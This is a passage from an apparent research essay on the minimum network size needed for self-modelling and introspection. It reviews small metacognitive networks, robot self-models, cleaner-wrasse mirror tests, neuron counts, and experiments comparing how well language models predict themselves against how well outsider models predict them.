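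Their next reason is that true introspection would need unlimited recursion, which a transformer's fixed number of layers can't provide. But their own construction needs only *T* steps, and written reasoning lets a model take more steps. They reply that written reasoning works on words and doesn't simulate the parameters underneath. This is true, but it matters much less for whether a model can tell that it is unsure than for redesigning the network from within.

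They also note that a model's reports about itself may just repeat its training text. Lindsey's planted states are meant to avoid this problem.

The prefix "quasi" compares language models with a standard that people don't meet either. Nobody can simulate their own neurons for even a second, yet people can notice that they are unsure or have a song stuck in their heads. So even if Zhang and colleagues are right about self-improvement, their threshold does not indicate the size at which these more modest abilities appear.

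### A handful of neurons

The question of how small a network can have the more modest abilities resembles an earlier one in consciousness research. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, pointed out that many theories name a mechanism as the source of consciousness, and that a tiny network can usually have the same mechanism. Feedback needs only two neurons connected to each other, synchronous firing needs three, and a competition in which the strongest signal wins and then holds steady needs seven.

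Their most elaborate example is directed at a theory on which consciousness requires a cluster of neurons that share a rich range of states and are only loosely linked to the rest. The example has nine neurons in three groups of three, with very weak links between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits. The three neurons in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, and each later bit takes half as long as the one before, so they agree on every bit in under 200 milliseconds, however large *p* is. Nine neurons can therefore score arbitrarily high on the proposed measure of complexity.

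The example is a little unfair because it moves most of the complexity from the network into a neuron that can hold a million bits. Any threshold stated as a number of units has the same problem, including von Neumann's, which he warned would depend on how one defined the parts.

Defenders of the theories can reply that a conscious network must also be large. Herzog and colleagues ask them to imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours. There is no obvious reason for this network to be more conscious than a line of three. This shows that size isn't enough, though it might still be necessary alongside something else. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) add in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that if a theory needs an extra ingredient to exclude small networks, that ingredient may explain more than the original mechanism does.

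Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts work as a whole, accept that two neurons connected in a loop are slightly conscious. They have to explain why a human brain, which contains billions of such loops, seems to have only one consciousness.

Higher-order theories are the most relevant to self-models because they require a system to represent its own mental states. Doerig and colleagues think these theories face a dilemma. If a "higher-order thought" is just a second stage of computation about the first, then any two-stage program qualifies. If it means human-like thought, proponents have to specify which other systems can have it.

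The same argument applies to self-modelling, since very small networks can meet the definition, and researchers have built some.

### Networks that bet on their own answers

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, joined two small networks together. A task network classified patterns, and a betting network watched it and put out a high or a low bet on whether its answer was right. The task network also had to reproduce its input as its output. For each matching pair of input and output neurons, the betting network had one unit that computed the difference, and these units fed two more, for the high and the low bet. If the task network had 100 such pairs, the betting network would need 102 units and about 200 adjustable weights. (In earlier work, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, had a second network reproduce the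 internal states of the first, or use them for another task.)

The simulated networks were meant to imitate GY, a patient with blindsight who can often locate things in part of his visual field while reporting that he doesn't see them. When the things were faint, he was right 74% of the time but bet badly on his answers, and when they were clear he bet well. The networks seemed to do the same with noisy and clean patterns. A bet is advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. The networks made advantageous bets 48.5% of the time on noisy patterns, which is about chance level, and 66% of the time on clean ones.

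A different calculation from the same results is more revealing. It gives the share of right answers, and the share of wrong ones, that were followed by a high bet:

| | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GY, faint | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clean | 63% | 23% |

GY's bets on faint stimuli were not a useful guide to his accuracy. But on noisy patterns, the networks were four times as likely to bet high after a right answer as after a wrong one. Their bets scored near chance only because they usually bet low, which is a mistake when most answers are right. So the networks' bets tracked their accuracy even in the condition meant to represent a lack of awareness.

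In another simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained the betting network on random patterns, reset the task network, and taught it to recognise strings of letters that followed certain rules, without training the betting network further. After brief training, the task network was right 72% of the time, and high bets followed 51% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Some of the betting network's ability to judge accuracy had therefore carried over to a task it had not been trained on.

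This is simple metacognition. It is not privileged access, which is self-knowledge that an equally capable outsider lacks, because an outsider who could see the same inputs and outputs could make the same bets. In a third simulation, of a card game, the betting network did read the task network's internal layer, but it also learned from the same wins and losses as the task network. Pasquali and colleagues doubt that it represented accuracy at all, and they say that none of their networks is conscious.

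### Robots that learn their own shape

A system can also model its body. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motors that had to work out how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. Then it chose the movement for which the simulations' predictions differed most, because the outcome would rule out the most candidates, and repeated the process. It used the best simulation to plan a way of walking. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a different gait.

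Later robots used neural networks for the same purpose. In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson trained one on about 1,000 random movements of a robotic arm, and the arm used this self-model to pick up and place objects. After they swapped in a deformed part, the arm could detect that its self-model no longer matched its body and relearn it. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues trained a network on camera views of an arm to predict which points in space the arm would occupy in a given pose.

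These are self-models by the definition used here, since the robots use them to predict and control what they do. But a leg is easier to model than a set of activations, because it doesn't change shape while the robot is modelling it.

### Classifiers that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave ordinary classifiers the harder subject. One set of networks read handwritten digits, using a single hidden layer between the pixels and the output. The output layer had to name the digit and also predict the activation of every neuron in the hidden layer. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

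total error = *w*꜀ × (error on the digit) + *w*ₛ × (average squared error of the self-predictions).

Raising *w*ₛ makes self-prediction count for more. The team tried values from 1 to 50, with hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons, and trained each version ten times.

The networks that predicted themselves became simpler. Their final weights lay closer together, and the estimated number of parameters they effectively used fell, usually further as *w*ₛ rose. Accuracy on the digits barely changed. A larger image classifier, which predicted a layer of 2,000 neurons and that layer's input, also became simpler, as did a film-review classifier with 128 hidden neurons. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network can make self-prediction easier by becoming more predictable. This fits the limit on storage, since a system with fewer distinct states is easier to summarise.

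The exceptions were the digit networks with 64 and 128 hidden neurons, which failed to learn the digits properly at the two highest values of *w*ₛ. The same networks managed both tasks at lower values, so this size threshold applies to doing two tasks at once when one counts for 20 or 50 times as much as the other.

The smallest of them has about 55,000 parameters, and 4,160 of these (8%) produce the self-predictions. The largest has about 670,000, and 263,000 of these (39%) produce the self-predictions. The share rises because each of the *n* predictions in this design reads all *n* activations, which takes *n*² weights. A layer of 16,000 neurons would need 256 million weights. Making a network larger doesn't make it easier to model completely, because there is also more to model.

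It is unclear how much self-knowledge these networks have. The output layer reads the same activations it has to predict, so it could get a perfect score by copying them. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, an online post about the study, reports that the weights moved towards plain copying but didn't reach it. A reader of the post suggested another shortcut, in which the network always predicts zero and training shrinks the activations until that is nearly true. Making every activation and prediction ten times smaller makes the squared error a hundred times smaller, with no gain in self-knowledge.

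The narrower spread of the final weights counts somewhat against this explanation, because a network with tiny activations would need larger weights to classify the digits as confidently as before. The direct test, which the team agreed was worth doing, would penalise large activations without asking for self-predictions and check whether the networks become just as simple. Another reader noted that the paper doesn't report how accurate the self-predictions were, so it is better evidence about how training a network to model itself changes the network than about how well a small network can model itself.

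### What a claim about a large threshold has to name

A network with a few hundred adjustable weights can bet on its own answers better than chance, and one with a few thousand can attempt to predict 64 of its own activations. If introspection requires billions of parameters, it must therefore involve something these systems lack.

The designer of each small network chose the one thing it would monitor, supplied the connections and trained it on the correct answers. A language model in an injection experiment has to detect one of thousands of possible concepts, usually without being trained to, and report it in words. Each of these differences might require a larger network, but for different reasons. For example, a small model might fail only because it can't follow the question.

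A tester can check for this by training a small separate classifier on the activations of a model that fails. If the classifier can detect when a concept has been planted, the activations contained the information but the model lacked a way to get it into its answer.

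## What animal tests and neuron counts can show

The designers of the small networks and robots chose what those systems would monitor, whereas nobody makes that choice for an animal. Researchers can also count the neurons in an animal's brain, so animals seem to offer a more natural way to find out how large a self-modelling network has to be.

### The mirror mark test

The best-known test dates from 1970, when the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave four chimpanzees a mirror. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), the chimpanzees first threatened their reflections as if they were strangers. After a few days, they used the mirror to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they had never seen. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on one eyebrow and one ear. When they next saw the mirror, all four touched the marks. A chimpanzee that took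 its reflection for another animal would have had no reason to touch its own face. Macaques continued to treat their reflections as strangers.

Gallup concluded that chimpanzees are self-aware, meaning they can become the object of their own attention. He also argued that this ability comes with others, such as thinking about one's own past and about what others believe. Passing the mirror test shows only that an animal has used its reflection to learn something about its body, and that knowledge is a kind of self-model. The animal need not have introspected, because a mark on the face is not an internal state.

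### A fish that passes

The cleaner wrasse is a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections, then spent several days making odd movements, such as swimming upside down, before visiting the mirror more calmly. The team then injected a parasite-sized spot of brown gel under the throat skin of eight fish. A wrasse can't touch its throat directly, but it can scrape it against a rock.

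Wrasses sometimes scrape their heads anyway, so the team counted only the four fish with marks on their throats. Three of them scraped their throats, 37 times in all, when they had a brown mark and could see the mirror. None did so without a mark, with a transparent mark, or with a brown mark and the mirror covered. The fish that scraped most was one of three that had shown little of the earlier aggression or odd movement, which counts somewhat against the idea that animals must go through those stages first.

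*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the test with 14 new fish, all of which scraped. Across the two studies, 17 of 18 fish (94%) passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees.

Gallup was unconvinced. The marks looked like parasites, and he told Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* that wrasses have a "hardwired preoccupation" with parasites. Buehler's *This tiny fish can recognize itself in a mirror. Is it self-aware?* (2019) reported that a wrasse may mistake its reflection for another fish and scrape itself to tell that fish about a parasite on its throat. Gallup and Anderson (2020) maintained in *Self-Recognition in Animals* that only humans and some great apes have shown convincing evidence of recognising themselves. They also suggested that scraping might be contagious, like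 yawning.

The 2022 experiments answer some of this. Six fish that had already passed spent two hours looking through glass at a neighbour with a brown mark on its throat, and none of them scraped. If scraping were contagious, or a signal to a fish with a parasite, they should have scraped here too. The result does not rule out that a fish scrapes only when the marked fish it sees copies its movements.

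Changing the colour of the mark was less decisive. None of six fish scraped at blue or green marks. Kohda and colleagues think this is because a wrasse has no reason to remove something that doesn't look like a parasite, but a hardwired interest in parasites would produce the same result.

The injected marks might also itch. When the team injected the gel about 3 millimetres deep, fish scraped as often without a mirror as with one. Fish with ordinary shallow marks never scraped without a mirror, so those marks can't have itched much. But a faint sensation combined with the sight of the mark might still prompt scraping.

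Still photographs remove both the sensation and the copied movements. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, took eight fish that had never carried a mark and showed each one a photograph of itself with a brown spot on the throat. Six scraped their throats. None did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. The numbers are small, and one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes while three scraped only once, but this experiment is the best answer to Gallup so far.

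The same study used edited photographs to test what the fish recognised. Before living with a mirror, ten wrasses attacked their own photograph about as often as a stranger's. Afterwards they attacked their own an average of 1.4 times in five minutes and the stranger's 20.2 times. They mostly tolerated their own face on a stranger's body (2.1 attacks) but not a stranger's face on their own body (19.0).

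Wrasses may also learn their size from a mirror. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of strangers to 15 fish. The strangers were 10% larger than the viewer, the same size, or 10% smaller. At first the fish threatened strangers of all three sizes. Eight then lived with a mirror for a week, after which they threatened the larger and equal-sized strangers less than the smaller ones. The other seven had no mirror and didn't change. Larger wrasses usually win fights, so the fish with mirrors seem to have learned their own size. However, they could instead have remembered the reflection as an evenly matched rival and compared each stranger with that rival.

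In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues marked nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, and six scraped themselves within two hours of seeing one. A few days later, three of the fish picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, apparently watching the reflection. Sogawa and colleagues think these fish already recognised themselves and were learning how mirrors work. Their conclusion that wrasses are self-aware before they see a mirror seems premature. When five of nine inexperienced fish scraped themselves in 2022, the team thought the result could count for or against self-recognition, because critics expect an animal new to mirrors to fail.

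The researchers' interpretation has grown bolder. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues thought that wrasses pass the test without being self-aware. By 2024 Kobayashi and colleagues were calling the wrasse the first non-human animal shown to have "private self-awareness", meaning awareness of its own mental states. According to Distillations, the philosopher Alain Morin replied that the photograph study shows at most one tiny aspect of this. Morin's view seems closer to the evidence, which concerns what the fish know about their faces and bodies.

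### Animals that decline hard questions

Uncertainty is an internal state, so tests of whether animals can detect it come closer to measuring introspection. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal played rats a burst of noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds, which the rats had to classify as short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned none. On most trials, a rat could instead decline to answer and receive three pellets. Rats declined more often when the length was near the middle of the range. On difficult lengths, they were also more accurate when they chose to answer than when they had to.

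Clint Perry and Andrew Barron found something similar in honeybees in 2013. The bees had to pick a target by its position above or below a bar, and got sugar for a right choice and a bitter liquid for a wrong one. They could also leave without choosing, and did so more often on hard trials.

Associative learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has been rewarded in similar circumstances, can explain both results. A rat learns that answering "short" is rewarded after a 2-second noise and "long" after an 8-second one. After a noise of intermediate length, each answer has been rewarded only some of the time, while declining has always been rewarded, so the rat declines. It can learn this habit without knowing that it is uncertain.

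This also explains why the rats were more accurate on trials they chose to take. Suppose a rat hears the same 3.6-second noise 100 times. On 50 trials it sounds clearly short, and the rat gets 48 right. On the other 50 it sounds middling, and the rat guesses and gets 25 right. The rat scores 73% if it has to answer every time, but if it declines whenever the noise sounds middling, it scores 96% on the trials it takes.

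Such a rat still tracks its confidence in the loose sense that a digit-reading machine does when it sends hard-to-read envelopes to a clerk. But the rat is responding to the noise, so the result doesn't show that it has introspected.

Memory tests make this explanation harder to defend. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to accept or decline a question about the order of past events before they could answer it. They had already learned to decline hard trials in a task that involved judging the lengths of arcs. A habit tied to particular arcs would have helped little with the new questions.

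Apart from studies of whether rats decline tests, the evidence on rats is mixed. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* reports that rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information from there than when it didn't. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of the four rats looked for information in the way the test required.

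### Counting neurons

Most recent neuron counts use a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. *All brains are made of this* relies on it for 27 species of mammal. Researchers dissolve the brain in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in a few tiny samples, and use a stain to find what share came from neurons. If one hundred-thousandth of the liquid contains 150 nuclei, the brain had about 15 million cells. If the stain marks 60% of the nuclei, about 9 million of those cells were neurons.

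| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 257 billion (one African elephant) | 1 of 3 Asian elephants passed the mark test |
| Human | 86 billion | About 65% pass the mark test by 18 months |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion (estimated from brain size) | About 40% passed the mark test |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | Fails the mark test without training; declines hard trials |
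| Magpie | 0.9 billion | 2 of 5 passed the mark test |
| Rat | 0.2 billion | Declines hard trials |
| Cleaner wrasse | Fewer than 0.046 billion | 17 of 18 passed the mark test |
| Honeybee | About 0.001 billion (older estimate) | Declines hard trials |

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues produced the neuron counts for elephants, humans, macaques and rats, and Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues produced those for magpies. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) gives the wrasse figure, an average of 45.7 million cells in three fish. That count includes other cells as well as neurons, so the number of neurons must be lower. The fish were small, though, and larger wrasses may have more.

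Success on the mark test doesn't rise with the number of neurons. Macaques have at least 140 times as many neurons as the wrasse but fail without training, and most studies of dogs, pigs, pandas and parrots also report failure. The one elephant that passed ignored the marks when researchers tested her again two months later.

Some of these failures may have little to do with self-recognition. An animal that covers itself in mud may not care about a spot of paint, and a dog may care more about its scent than its appearance. Macaques have started using mirrors to inspect themselves after training that linked what they saw to what they felt. A macaque brain is evidently large enough for this behaviour even though it doesn't appear without training, so this is another case where the onset differs from the floor.

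### From neurons to parameters

A model's parameter is more like a synapse, the connection between two neurons, than a neuron, so the wrasse's 46 million cells are a poor guide to its equivalent model size. Human neurons have very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. If the same were true of the wrasse, its brain would have at most 46 billion synapses by the low figure and 460 billion by the high one. The fish's brain could then be about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, although its cell count is much smaller than the parameter count of any current chatbot.

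Cell counts also don't measure how neurons are connected. Estienne and colleagues found that two parts of the brain are unusually large in wrasses but don't contain an unusually large share of its cells. The extra size comes from thick bundles of fibres that connect the regions. Brains also contain many loops, so an animal looking in a mirror can use the same neurons many times to work on a problem, whereas a transformer uses each layer only once per token.

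Many neurons are not used for self-modelling. About 98% of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and a large body with a trunk presumably needs a lot of coordination. The wrasse, on the other hand, finds food by spotting small dark dots on fish and can tell other wrasses apart by their faces, so it had already evolved most of the abilities the test requires. A language model of any size starts with none of these abilities and has to get them from training.

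*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares brains and computers without matching their parts. It estimates how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate what would be enough, so the true minimum could be lower.

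If a model uses two operations per active parameter for each token and runs at ten tokens a second, 10¹³ operations per second would support 500 billion active parameters, and 10¹⁷ would support 5,000 trillion. The wrasse has about one brain cell for every 1,900 human neurons, so scaling down in proportion gives a wrasse-sized model of between 270 million and 2.7 trillion active parameters. That range includes every model in the conflicting introspection results, from 1 billion parameters to 405 billion. At 100 tokens a second, both ends of the range would be ten times smaller.

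The wrasse can set an upper limit in neurons but not a useful one in parameters. If the photograph studies hold up, a brain with fewer than 46 million neurons is enough to recognise one's own face, which would contradict the view that this takes billions. The studies don't set a lower limit, because a smaller brain that nobody has tested might also be enough. Even an exact conversion from neurons to parameters would give only the size of a network that can learn what it looks like, which may be very different from the size needed to notice a thought that someone has planted in it.

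## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

A tester can ask a language model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation and check whether it was right. Larger models will probably score higher, but that would not by itself show that they have better self-models, because larger models predict nearly everything better, including what other models will do. For example, anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can predict how most chatbots will answer a question about it, and a chatbot can predict its own answer in the same way.

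The remedy is to have an outsider, usually another model, predict the same behaviour from the same evidence, and to subtract its score. Any advantage that remains may be privileged access. Suppose a tester trains models of four sizes to predict their own answers. For each one, the tester also trains an outsider of the same size, from another developer, on the same record of those answers:

| Parameters | Model predicting itself | Outsider predicting the model | Difference |
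|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38% | 33% | 5 points |
| 4 billion | 46% | 41% | 5 points |
| 16 billion | 54% | 49% | 5 points |
| 64 billion | 62% | 57% | 5 points |

Self-prediction and the outsiders' predictions both improve by 24 points as the models get larger, so the improvement is not evidence that self-knowledge grows with size. On these figures, every model has a little knowledge of itself that its outsider lacks, and the largest model has no more of it than the smallest. With 2,000 questions per score, chance could move each difference between a model's score and its outsider's by about 3 points either way. The test can therefore show an advantage at each size, but it can't rule out a small change in that advantage between sizes.

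### Training two models on the same record

The usual version of this test comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Binder, Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. One question gave the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked the model what the second character of its response would be if asked for the next country. When asked directly, the model said "Togo", so the correct prediction was "o". If the team had asked for the whole response, the model could have ignored the hypothetical and simply named the next country. The team didn't let the models reason in writing.

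M1 is the model whose behaviour is in question, and M2 is the outsider. Each was trained on 30,000 examples of M1's behaviour, with the same mix of examples. Both then predicted M1's behaviour on six kinds of task that were not in the training.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Lack of data apparently doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

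GPT-3.5's results show why the outsiders' score has to be subtracted. Training raised the model's self-prediction score from 16.3% to 37.3%, about three quarters of GPT-4o's, but it beat the outsiders by only 0.8 points. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so comparing them can't give a threshold in parameters.

Another result is hard to explain by the training examples alone, which showed only M1's most likely answer, not how often it would give others. A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict a 70% chance that its answer's second letter is "a". On this kind of task, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points after training on its own answers, compared with 21.3 points with cross-prediction training.

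To change M1's behaviour, the team then trained it, the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about M1 itself, but it also altered M1's answers to other prompts. Where M1's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If M1 had been relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. Still, the extra training might have shifted the predictions and the behaviour separately, in the same direction.

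Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with an outsider in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a hint would change its answer to a question. The training labels described the original model, and a second part of the training held the model's behaviour close to the original, though it still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The drifted model also explained itself better than the outsider did, which was a fresh copy of the original model trained on the drifted model's behaviour. Without the restraint on behaviour, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. So a model of 8 billion parameters can learn to describe its current behaviour, but whether it does depends on how it is trained.

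In *Looking Inward*, models lost their advantage at predicting themselves on tasks closer to what a user might care about. One task was to predict whether Llama would abandon its answer if the user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Training a model to predict itself also didn't clearly improve its performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one that required it to coordinate with a copy of itself.

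### Twenty-one models without special training

Those models needed training before they could predict themselves well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for self-knowledge in 21 open models that had no such training and ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They chose grammar because a tester can measure a model's preference between two sentences without asking the model. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence. If the natural logarithm of that probability is −30 for "The keys are here" and −34 for "The keys is here", the difference is 4, so the model gives the first sentence about 55 times the probability of the second. They calculated this difference for pairs of sentences. They then asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, 1 or 2, and calculated its preference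 from the probabilities it gave the two replies. If a model's replies draw on its own preferences, the two measures should rise and fall together.

A second experiment applied the same method to next-word prediction. Some passages came from Wikipedia and recent news. Others were grammatical nonsense or random words, which have no right answer that could make all the models agree.

A model's replies might match its own preferences better than they match another model's simply because the two models learned from different text. So the team measured how similar each pair of models was in its direct preferences, and included near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, its replies should match them more closely than similarity alone predicts.

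They found no bonus in either experiment. On grammar, a model's replies fitted its near-twin's preferences about as well as its own. After the team adjusted for how similar the models were, each model's replies fitted its own preferences slightly less well than expected. The team also found no bonus when it analysed the largest models alone, so these tasks give no sign that one appears at any size in the tested range. Larger models' replies fitted their own measured preferences better, but they also fitted those of other large models better. Comparing each model only with itself could therefore have made introspection seem to grow with size.

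The correlation between replies and preferences on grammar never exceeded 0.25, even within a model, so the null result left little room for an advantage to appear. The similarity control could also miss real introspection. Suppose a model's replies were a noisy reading of its own preferences and correlated 0.2 with them. If another model's preferences correlated 0.5 with the first model's, the replies would correlate 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with the other model's preferences. Similarity predicts the same drop, so the first model would show no advantage beyond it despite introspecting. The results don't fit this case well, because dissimilar models matched better than it implies. But the study is better evidence against a large self-advantage in untrained models than against introspection of any kind.

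### Guessing a temperature

A model's temperature setting seems a better target, since it isn't in the training text and can change between conversations. But Gemini gave the correct report that Comșa and Shanahan count as minimal introspection only after they told it that it had this setting. Before that, it usually answered that it had no temperature, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. At a high temperature, it gave the wrong answer even after being told that it had the setting.

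If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the model can only infer it from the tokens that the software picks. The model could still do this better than an outsider, because its activations for earlier tokens may indicate the probability the model gave each possible next token. A run of unlikely picks would suggest a high temperature.

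Song and colleagues tested for this advantage in their temperature study. They took sentences that four models had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above, and had all four guess the setting from each sentence and the request that had produced it. The models that wrote the sentences guessed no better than the others, and neither group beat chance. This removes the temperature example as evidence of privileged access, but it is weak evidence about any other internal state, because a test that every model fails can't show whether one knows more than another.

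### Choosing an outsider for each size

In the invented example at the start of this section, the tester compared each model with an outsider of its own size. If the tester had used the 1-billion-parameter outsider for every model, and it had scored 33% each time, the difference would have grown from 5 points to 29. If the tester had used the 64-billion-parameter outsider for every model, and it had scored 57% each time, the differences would have been −19, −11, −3 and 5 points, and privileged access would have seemed to appear between 16 and 64 billion parameters. The same self-prediction scores can therefore produce a flat line, a steady rise or an apparent onset, depending on the outsider.

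Equal size doesn't guarantee equal skill, but testing a pair in both directions largely deals with this. Suppose a score is the sum of how skilled the predictor is and how predictable the target is, plus an advantage if they are the same model. Adding the two self-prediction scores and subtracting the two cross-prediction scores cancels both skill and predictability. For Llama and GPT-4o this gives

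(48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 15 points

as the average advantage. Real scores needn't add up so neatly, but this figure is safer than either difference alone.

What it doesn't cancel is resemblance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what particular patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. They inserted each pattern directly into the model that had to describe it. A judge compared the descriptions with reference answers:

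| Model giving the description | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the assistant version) | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after learning to translate the activations | 74.1 |

A model nearly nine times the size did worse, so general ability does not explain the advantage. But the two close relatives did as well as the model itself, and a translation step closed most of the larger model's gap. The advantage seems to come largely from an internal format that the model shares with its close relatives.

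A tie with a near-copy is hard to interpret. An exact copy could predict the original perfectly by working out what it would do itself, so a tie with it can't show whether either model has access to its own states. A dissimilar model may lose for reasons unrelated to introspection. It makes sense to compare the model with both a near-copy and a model of the same size from another family, and to score the near-copy only on questions where its behavior differs from the original's. Beating the near-copy on those questions is much better evidence of privileged access than beating a dissimilar model.

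Two conflicting results with nearly the same pair of models suggest that the amount and breadth of training matter too. Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predict how Qwen's answers would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the assistant version of Llama and a much wider range of changes to prompts, such as renaming a variable in code. Each model was trained on 23,944 examples about itself or about the other, and neither predicted itself better than the other did.

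Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. Privileged access may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn from the examples how its target generally behaves before it starts to use any private information it has, and that learning takes longer on a broad task. If so, an 8-billion-parameter model could pass or fail depending on how long the tester trains it, and a plot of scores against model size would partly show how quickly models of each size learn.

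Capable outsiders are also hard to beat on this task. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained 8-billion-parameter models, using only the transcript and no training on the task. It also roughly matched a Qwen model with 397 billion total parameters that was trained to predict itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour, even when the replacements came from stronger models. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review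 of research on network internals, still treats privileged access as a hypothesis.

The tester should also match the computation available to the two models, because an outsider with enough of it could run the target model and read off the answer. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The tester should give both models the same number of tokens to think with and train the outsider until its score stops improving. Both can then predict a third model that neither has an advantage in predicting. If they do equally well, the outsider is a fair match.

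Suitable open models exist at about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and about 70 billion (Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B). Testing all four on the same task, with the same training, would be a modest first step toward measuring how privileged access changes with model size. Li and colleagues list the effect of a model's capacity on privileged access as an open question.

### Tracing a report to its cause

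In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the mechanism behind a model's correct self-reports, which a comparison with even a well-matched outsider can't reveal. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines according to hidden, randomly chosen weights for noise, price and three other features. The training data included only the correct choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model for the weights and compared its answer with the weights its own choices implied.

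Before this training, every model larger than 0.6 billion parameters did better than chance at describing how it chose, and larger models did better still. This is probably because common sense, such as a preference for quiet machines, shaped both the choices and the descriptions. An outsider with the same common sense would presumably have done as well, but common sense doesn't help predict choices based on random weights.

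After training, models of every size chose well, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report the random weights. With better training settings, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights after 1,000 steps, while its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

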